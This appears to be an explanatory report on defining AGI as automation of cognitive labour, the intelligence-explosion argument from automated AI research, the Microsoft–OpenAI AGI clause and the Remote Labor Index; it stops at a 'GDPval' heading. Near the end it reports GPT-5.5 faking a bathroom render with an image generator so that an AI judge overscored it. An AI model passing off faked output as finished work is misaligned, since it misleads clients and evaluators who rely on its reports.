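# Artificial general intelligence as the automation of cognitive labour, and the route through AI that does AI research

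## The terms and the argument in outline

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all human cognitive labour at least as well as people can. Cognitive labour is work that someone could in principle do by thinking and using a computer, without needing a body. It includes bookkeeping, programming and much of science, but not plumbing. Some other definitions of AGI set a very different standard.

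AI research here means all the work of making better AI systems, which much of the literature calls AI R&D (research and development). This work is itself cognitive labour, so an AI system able to do it could help build its successor, which could help build the next. Some researchers argue that progress in AI would then grow faster than exponentially. Discussions of this idea often treat three claims as one: that AI helps with AI research, that AI could do all of it, and that progress would then accelerate on its own. The first claim is largely settled. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But a company whose AI writes all its code could still depend on people to decide what the code is for, and progress might slow even at a company with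 no human researchers.

### Making and running a large model

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. Developers train these networks rather than writing out instructions for the tasks they will do. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training, developers feed the network very large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, when the network makes mistakes. The result is essentially a large file of weights. Developers then improve this raw model and adapt it for use, a stage called post-training. In mathematics and coding, for instance, a model can attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds, which reduces the need for answers written by people.

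Running a trained model is called inference. Every answer takes some computation, and developers have recently made large gains by having models use more of it to generate intermediate steps before answering. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that acts with limited human oversight. Given a goal, it can write a program, run it, check the result and try something else, in some cases for hours.

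All of this takes computing power, or compute. Training compute builds a model and inference compute runs it. A company also needs a lot of experimental compute to test ideas before committing to an expensive training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Some of the experiments were what developers call "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for a final training run. This is an outsider's estimate for one company in one year, though Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite similar ratios for Chinese companies in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

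A company can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as methods improve. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. These gains matter for the argument because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

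### What the staff do

*When AI builds itself* (2026), written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published by Anthropic, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training, while research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Since this report uses "AI research" for both parts, "science" is a better name for the second.

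Much of the daily work on either side is unglamorous. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) mentions adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and comparing model outputs. As people become more senior, they have to define more of the problem themselves. A new employee at Anthropic might be told to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out how to do it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

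A project Anthropic published in April 2026 shows the whole sequence and where AI currently fits into it. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for the problem people would face in supervising AI more capable than themselves. Human researchers chose the question and decided how to score an answer. Their scale ran from the weak model's performance alone to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and a method's score was the share of that gap it closed.

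Next came the work that takes up most of a research project, which is to propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, run the experiment, read the result and propose something else. Two human researchers spent about a week on this and closed roughly 23% of the gap. Agents running on Claude, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97%. They used about $18,000 of compute and 800 cumulative hours, perhaps ten times the hours of two people working an ordinary week. The last stage is to test whether the method works on the large models a company sells, and here the result did not transfer cleanly. The agents designed every experiment, which is science by any reasonable definition, but they worked on a problem that people had already made measurable.

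### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems take over more and more of the tasks in AI research. This is the step with the most direct evidence: benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), controlled experiments, and records from inside AI companies.

2. Many copies work at once. A company can run as many copies of a model as its inference compute allows, so the evidence here is mostly arithmetic. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a short chunk of text. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing one number by the other gives 20 million researchers, with a stated range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands. The sum assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it leaves nothing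 for paying customers.

3. This larger workforce improves AI faster than the human staff could alone. How much faster depends on what else research requires, such as experimental compute, data and time. Studies of uplift (how many times more productive people are with AI than without it) bear on this step, as do models of partly automated research.

4. The improved AI does research better, and since efficiency gains also make models cheaper to run, there can be more of it. Tests of successive models on the same research tasks are evidence here, along with the falling price of a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues reckon that, once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

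5. If the gains from each round outrun the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement, progress accelerates. No company has yet automated all its research, so nobody can watch this happen. The evidence is indirect: historical data on how much effort past improvements took, which researchers feed into mathematical models of growth.

Surveys and forecasts bear on all five steps, but at second hand, because the people answering are mostly weighing the same evidence.

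A made-up case shows how much the argument depends on the "if" in step 5. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, and each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. Twice the workers need one and a half times as long to do three times the work, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research and each generation is better than the last. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. The waiting times add up to four times the first wait, and efficiency in this toy model becomes infinite at that point.

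Chan and colleagues list four frictions, one of which is rising difficulty. Limits on compute and data could also hold back step 3, as could slow processes such as training runs that last three months or more. Tasks that resist automation could prevent step 1 from finishing. They acknowledge that feedback loops are not new, since better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips. The share of the work that the technology contributes to its own improvement would be new.

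### Turing and Good

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in a BBC radio talk, published as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected the machines to take control at some stage. In the talk, machines improve through education and by conversing with each other to sharpen their wits. Chan and colleagues cite it for the idea that AI systems would design ever-better successors, but the closest Turing comes to that is a remark that a well-educated machine would probably have investigated its own procedure for making choices.

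The statistician I. J. Good supplied the missing step in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed educating a machine to the level of a Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow, meaning one far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

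*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

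Later work does not support Good's word "unquestionably". He showed that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, but not that each improvement would make the next one come sooner. In the toy case with tripling work, his premise holds but progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence to make this point. In their models, the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

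### How AGI and automated AI research are related

An AI that can do all cognitive labour can do AI research, because AI research is part of cognitive labour. This inference is valid, but it depends on the word "all". If AGI is defined more loosely as AI that can do most cognitive labour, a system that could do nine-tenths of it would qualify, but the missing tenth might include the judgement of a good research scientist. In this report, full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in it at least as well as human staff and at no greater cost. The term describes what AI can do, so a company might reach full automation and still keep its researchers.

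An AI could be superb at AI research without being an artificial general intelligence. It might be poor at negotiating contracts or running a school, for example. In their models, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the economy changes little. They call the clean split a strong simplification, and think it plausible that a narrow acceleration would extend to other work with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and coding.

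Anthropic expects systems capable of automated AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about fields such as biology, where progress may depend on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the physical world. This disagreement matters because an AI that can only do AI research leads to AGI only if the systems it builds can learn the other kinds of work.

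Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and the expertise to use it. Tom Davidson, a co-author from the research organisation Forethought, similarly told Transformer in 2025 that the companies both build the models and produce the relevant training data, chiefly examples of people doing AI research.

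These reasons are stronger for engineering than for science. A computer can establish in minutes whether a piece of training code runs faster and still passes its checks. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Plenty of other office work is just as digital. AI research differs more because of the incentive to automate it, and because the people who do the work are also the ones best placed to automate it.

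### Terms with more than one meaning

"Recursive self-improvement" is the term that causes the most confusion. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and by that definition, Favaro and Clark write, "we are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon stop. By that definition it has been happening for years. This report also uses the term broadly, to mean that AI systems contribute to any degree to making better AI systems, however fast or slow the improvement.

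Hyper-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is the special case in which a model reaches infinity at a finite date, as the toy case did. Ord shows that some equations outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A singularity is a sign that something left out of the model must take over before the date at which the model reaches infinity.

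Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. AI companies have been adding people and chips rapidly, so faster progress at one of them doesn't show that its acceleration is self-sustaining.

This report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens without more hardware. An explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but such acceleration could also be too slow or too brief to count as an explosion. The exact threshold is unsettled, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise criterion to future work.

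## Definitions of AGI in terms of human work

Under definitions of AGI in terms of work, a machine has human-level intelligence if it can do what people do for a living. These definitions differ in whether they count tasks or whole occupations, whether they require most or all of them, and whether they compare the machine with a typical worker or the best in the field. They also differ in whether they include physical work, mention cost, or require the machine to work without supervision. Some require only that the machine be able to do the work, while others require that employers have actually given it the job.

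### The main labour-based definitions

The earliest of these definitions comes from Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that fully automated arms production would destabilise a confrontation between evenly matched powers, because each would feel pressure to start its build-up first. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the definition in its briefing *AGI*. It describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. That covers nearly all such operations, and factories and armies involve plenty of physical work. The standard of performance is vague, since a system can be usable without being as good as a person. The definition leaves out cost and supervision,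 and it requires only that people could use the systems, whether or not they do.

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which requires AI programs to be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). He measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. In lecture slides, he listed meeting planners, receptionists and computer programmers alongside housekeeping cleaners and roofing workers, so the test includes physical work. He left open how to count the jobs, which matters because a machine that could do the work of half of all job titles might replace far fewer than half of all workers, or do work that accounts for far less than half of all wages.

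The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It adds autonomy and raises the standard from acceptable to better than people. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that definitions like this one don't specify whether the comparison is with the best human at each task, an average one, or someone picked at random. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. The wording doesn't exclude plumbing or nursing. It also sets no limit on cost, so accounting would count towards the total even if the system that outperformed accountants cost a thousand times as much.

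Surveys of AI researchers also use the term "high-level machine intelligence" in two senses, so a forecast for one does not apply to the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the surveys led by Katja Grace define it as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than the charter's definition, and it includes cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, takes its definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, where the term means systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

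The second survey term, "full automation of labour", covers occupations instead of tasks. It means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption. They were also told to set aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The researchers who answered in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is surprising because the two milestones should nearly coincide, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

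If a definition of AGI requires AI to do less than all human work, it matters a great deal whether the work is counted in tasks or in whole occupations. For example, if every occupation consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 19 of the tasks in each, it can do 95% of all tasks but can't fully perform any occupation.

A number and a date would make the charter's "most" more precise, such as 90% of the economic roles that people held in 2025. The date keeps the list of roles fixed. A role is closer to an occupation than to a task, so failing at even one task in a role counts against the AI. The threshold still doesn't specify whether the 90% refers to job titles or to workers, or which workers the AI must match. It also leaves open how much the AI may cost, how autonomously it must work, whether it must actually be employed in these roles, and whether physical work counts. Well over a tenth of workers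 have physical jobs, so if those count, AI can't reach 90% without very good robots.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a lower threshold and a more practical test. In his "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would use the term "transformative AI", which he prefers to AGI, for AI that can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The weighting specifies how to count jobs, and the hiring decision reflects both quality and cost, because an employer has to consider both. METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert standard, including complicated projects that take months. This is more demanding than Mann's test in most respects, but it excludes physical work.

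Older ideas of general machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The restriction to cognitive labour therefore began partly because robots were poor at physical tasks. It also suits the argument about AI research, because AI researchers do nearly all of their work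 at a computer.

Most of these definitions describe what AI could do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this capability from two later stages: when companies build it into widely used products, and when its effects on jobs or productivity become measurable. The delay can be long. Productivity gains from electricity appeared across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began adopting it, although software spreads much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

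### Definitions based on ability

Three influential rival definitions leave out paid work. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed grading systems by performance and by generality. The performance scale runs from "no AI" through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. The generality scale separates systems built for particular tasks from those that can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. An emerging AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A competent AGI matches the median skilled adult, and Aguilera Briones takes this level to be closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. The scheme treats autonomy separately. One large gap, which Scientific American points out, is that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many of them make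 a system general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds its definition on the tests psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each. A score of 100% means AGI. The areas include school subjects, such as mathematics or reading and writing, and more basic abilities, such as working memory, visual processing and speed. Another area is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. The standard is one educated person, not the combined expertise of all of them, and the paper describes what it measures as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore meet the definition without knowing how to draft a merger agreement, because most educated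 adults don't know how to do that.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise. He doesn't count skill alone as intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If one program learns a game from ten examples and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure even if they end up playing equally well.

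Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether they require AI to be able to do tasks or to learn them. They favour learning, partly because it is easier to measure, since one can time how quickly a system learns a new task, whereas the list of tasks it should be able to do is endless. They criticise OpenAI's definition in particular for this reason. The criticism has some force, though Nilsson's use of a fraction of jobs shows that a long list needn't prevent measurement. Researchers could test a system on a sample of jobs if people could agree on how to choose the sample.

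### A system that can program but cannot learn

Some people base claims about AGI on coding ability. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models may already have reached a kind of AGI, and has noted that Claude codes at a level comparable to the company's top engineers. However, an AI system might do nearly all software work as well as a good professional but be unable to learn on the job. It would start each project with only what it knew when its training ended and any notes it was given, and would remember nothing afterwards.

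The table shows the verdict under each definition. The last column covers the case where the same system could also do nearly all other desk work, still without learning.

| Definition | Software work only | Nearly all desk work |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | No: too narrow, and it can't acquire knowledge | No: it still can't acquire knowledge |
| Nilsson's employment test | A small fraction of jobs | A large fraction, but no cleaning or roofing |
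| OpenAI's charter | No: software is not most valuable work | Depends on how one measures "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | No | No |
| Full automation of labour | No | No: physical occupations remain |
| 90% of 2025 roles | No | Possibly, if only desk roles count |
| METR | No | Yes, if it can manage projects lasting months |
| DeepMind's levels | High-level narrow AI | Probably competent or better at most tasks, but not at learning new skills |
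| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well short of 100% | At most 90% |
| Chollet | Skill alone earns no credit | Still no credit for skill alone |

None of the definitions counts the software system as AGI. It falls short of the labour-based ones mainly because its range is narrow, and adding the rest of office work would largely fix that. Hendrycks and colleagues treat its missing memory as a defect that extra skill cannot make up for. Chollet's measure depends on how quickly the system can learn something unfamiliar, which cannot be inferred from its record at work.

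Much of what makes an employee useful in their second year is what they learned in the first, such as why the database has an odd structure or which customer will complain if a button moves. The system in the example can do nearly all software work only if written notes can replace that kind of memory. If they can, an employer may not mind that the system never learns. How much a system can do without learning depends on the job as much as on the AI.

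Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a stronger claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions or DeepMind's levels. He left the economic definition undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Because he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, the exercise shows how much the choice of definition matters but does not independently test the systems.

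### Whether automated work stays valuable

Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects to the phrase "most economically valuable work" because work becomes less valuable once machines outperform people at it. People then mostly stop doing it and find other things to do. Nobody a thousand years ago would have guessed that so few of their descendants would farm, or that some would be rheumatologists and management consultants. Togelius thinks it preposterous to claim that any technology would outperform people at work they invented in response to it. He also notes that a skill's value depends heavily on its surroundings. A language model sent to the distant past with a computer and a big battery couldn't milk cows or bring in the harvest, and that economy could support only a few wise advisers.

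One reply is to count the work after the economy has adjusted. More than half of England's workers once farmed, and machines now do most of what they did. But farm machines don't do most of the valuable work in England today, because farming is now a small part of the economy. On this reading, AI is AGI only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work after people have moved to new jobs. In a simple economic model, AI would then earn more than half of national income, and human labour much less than half.

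This rules out tractors, but it fails if AI becomes very cheap. Suppose software could do every desk job for almost nothing. The price of desk work would collapse, as the price of grain did, and people would earn their living from manual work. AI's share of income might be tiny, in which case there would be no AGI by the adjusted definition, even though software could do every desk job.

The other reply is to fix a base year, as the threshold of 90% of 2025 roles does. Cheapness then no longer matters, because the roles and their weights stay the same. But ordinary software, improving for fifty years, could reach a fixed threshold without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived. Similarly, if the base were England when most people farmed and the threshold were half of all work, farm machinery would come close to qualifying as AGI. A 90% threshold makes such results less likely but doesn't rule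 them out.

Togelius's argument works better against "most" than against "all". The machines that replaced farm workers couldn't learn the jobs people moved into. People have stayed ahead of machines that each did a few things, but that is poor evidence about a machine that could learn new work as fast as people invent it. People could still stay ahead of the software system in the earlier example, which might do every desk job of 2025 but fail at new ones unless its developer retrained it. So a definition based on work probably needs some of Chollet's concern with learning if it's to remain useful as jobs change.

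### Economic value as the yardstick

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to measuring AGI by economic value at all. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, so every definition of it includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Counting only economically valuable work treats other work, such as unpaid care for one's own parents, as less valuable. They see leaving out physical tasks as a value judgement too. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues add that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated questions about what is worth building to a single economic measure. They count this among the ways that incentives or luck can give a field a goal it hasn't justified.

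A related objection is that the economic value of a system's work depends on more than the system's abilities. The price of tax advice, for example, depends on the tax code, the number of accountants and whether a machine can legally sign the form. If a government abolished income tax, a system that had barely qualified as AGI might no longer qualify, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by testing cognitive abilities directly, and accept that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

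That trade-off is also the best reply to the objection. People who care about AGI often care because of what it would do to jobs, wages and the tax base, and a finance minister can learn very little about those from a score for working memory. Such a score is also of little use for the argument about AI research, which depends on whether AI can do the researchers' work. The definition does involve a value judgement, but an explicit one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves call OpenAI's definition perhaps the most explicit about its values. The objection does succeed against anyone who treats the share of paid work that AI can do as a neutral measure of intelligence.

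Goldfeder and colleagues instead object that humans aren't general in the first place. Magnus Carlsen, whom most people consider the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They conclude that a definition tied to human abilities can't be called general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This disagreement matters little for a definition based on work, because people can already do the jobs in question, and a machine that could do them all would be just as important under a different name.

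### Restrepo's formal definition

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives "all" a precise meaning. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. For each kind, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is how much compute it takes to replicate one unit of human work. If computers can't do the work at all, α is infinite. As algorithms improve, α falls. The economy has AGI when α has become finite for every kind of work on the list. A single exception is enough to prevent it.

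The definition requires AI to be able to do a very wide range of work, but at any finite cost. Suppose it takes $2,000 of compute to replicate an hour with a therapist who charges $150. Therapy still meets the definition because α is finite, but patients would keep seeing the human therapist. Restrepo stresses this difference between what is feasible to automate and what people would choose to automate. High-level machine intelligence is harder to reach because machines must also be cheaper than human workers. Full automation of AI research is harder too, because it requires AI to cost no more than the human staff.

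Treating AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work also makes it independent of how much compute is available. A country could know how to automate all work but have too few chips to automate more than a little of it. In Restrepo's model, people would then still earn wages, but never more than the value of the compute that could replace them.

Two of Restrepo's assumptions are especially important. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need, and he counts the energy along with the compute. For work that seems to need a human touch, he assumes that enough compute can make up for its absence, for example by giving a patient a team of the world's best therapists at any hour. This is plausible when the patient wants to get better, but less so when the customer specifically wants a human. In Grace's surveys, respondents were told to leave those cases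 out.

In Restrepo's mathematics, the list contains every form of productive work. That would include jobs nobody has invented yet, so people have no new work to move to, and Togelius's objection does not apply. But Restrepo's verbal description of AGI, as the ability to do all work "currently accomplished by humans", covers only existing work and is still open to the objection.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

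For several years, the arrival of AGI was also a condition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

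The charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement described in them, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to check than the charter's, but it has little to do with the range of human work, because a very popular product might earn that much without being general.

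A threshold like this also gives each side an interest in whether AGI has been reached. Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration of AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity. Elon Musk also brought the definition of AGI into court, claiming in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

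The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, but the announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply. Several terms still depended on whether AGI had been reached, including Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers through Azure, its cloud service. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that the exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue "until AGI or through 2030".

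Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* notes the irony and reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had instead set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would "define what that means" when the time came.

In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement, and both companies published the announcement on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's text never mentions AGI, so readers have to compare the old and new terms to find out what happened to the clause.

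| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights | Until AGI | Licence now non-exclusive |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models through Azure | Until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
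| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| Compute limits if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to build AGI before a declaration | Yes | No mention |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | No mention |

The announcement says that the revenue payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, "as far as I can tell", and notes that The Verge agreed. They are right about the main commercial terms, because the exclusive rights have gone, the payments run to a fixed date, and the licence for models and products had already stopped depending on AGI in October. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company had a royalty-free frontier model "with all the IP rights" until 2032, according to Neowin's *Microsoft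 Q3 2026 Earnings*.

The companies' April announcement does not show that they deleted every reference to AGI from their contract. As of October, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods could still end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement mentions neither the methods nor the panel. The companies may have removed that condition along with the others, or it may remain in the contract, which neither has published in full.

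## Tests of how much cognitive work AI can do

A full test of a labour-based definition of AGI would give an AI system a fair sample of everything people do for a living and compare its work with theirs. The closest existing tests cover some of the work people do at a computer, and human experts judge the results. Other tests measure mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, one at a time.

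### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted five short animations to advertise a set of earbuds. The projects took professionals a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the average price was about $630.

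An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every pass.

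The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and many involve video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio or architecture. The researchers left out work that requires a team, a conversation with the client or physical labour. They also left out work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and most legal work, because it contains personal data. These omissions probably make the test easier. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the test harder. An automation rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of remote work.

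An ordinary professional would not necessarily score 100% either. The researchers kept only projects that a human had completed successfully, and another freelancer given the same brief might sometimes have disappointed the client.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible total of about $144,000. Many failures were basic. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

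Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that created the index with the company Scale AI. In November, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for that newer model, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

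Part of the rise up to July may have come from better test conditions. Some of the original agents had only an hour per project, but by July each model had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work. Better conditions don't explain all of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Training on the test projects is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers keep 230 of the 240 private.

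The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, which was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the model could see this, but an AI judge that struggles with 3D software can easily miss it.

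Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they took only minutes to make some digital art that would have taken a person hours. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how long a project one could safely give it.

### GDPval

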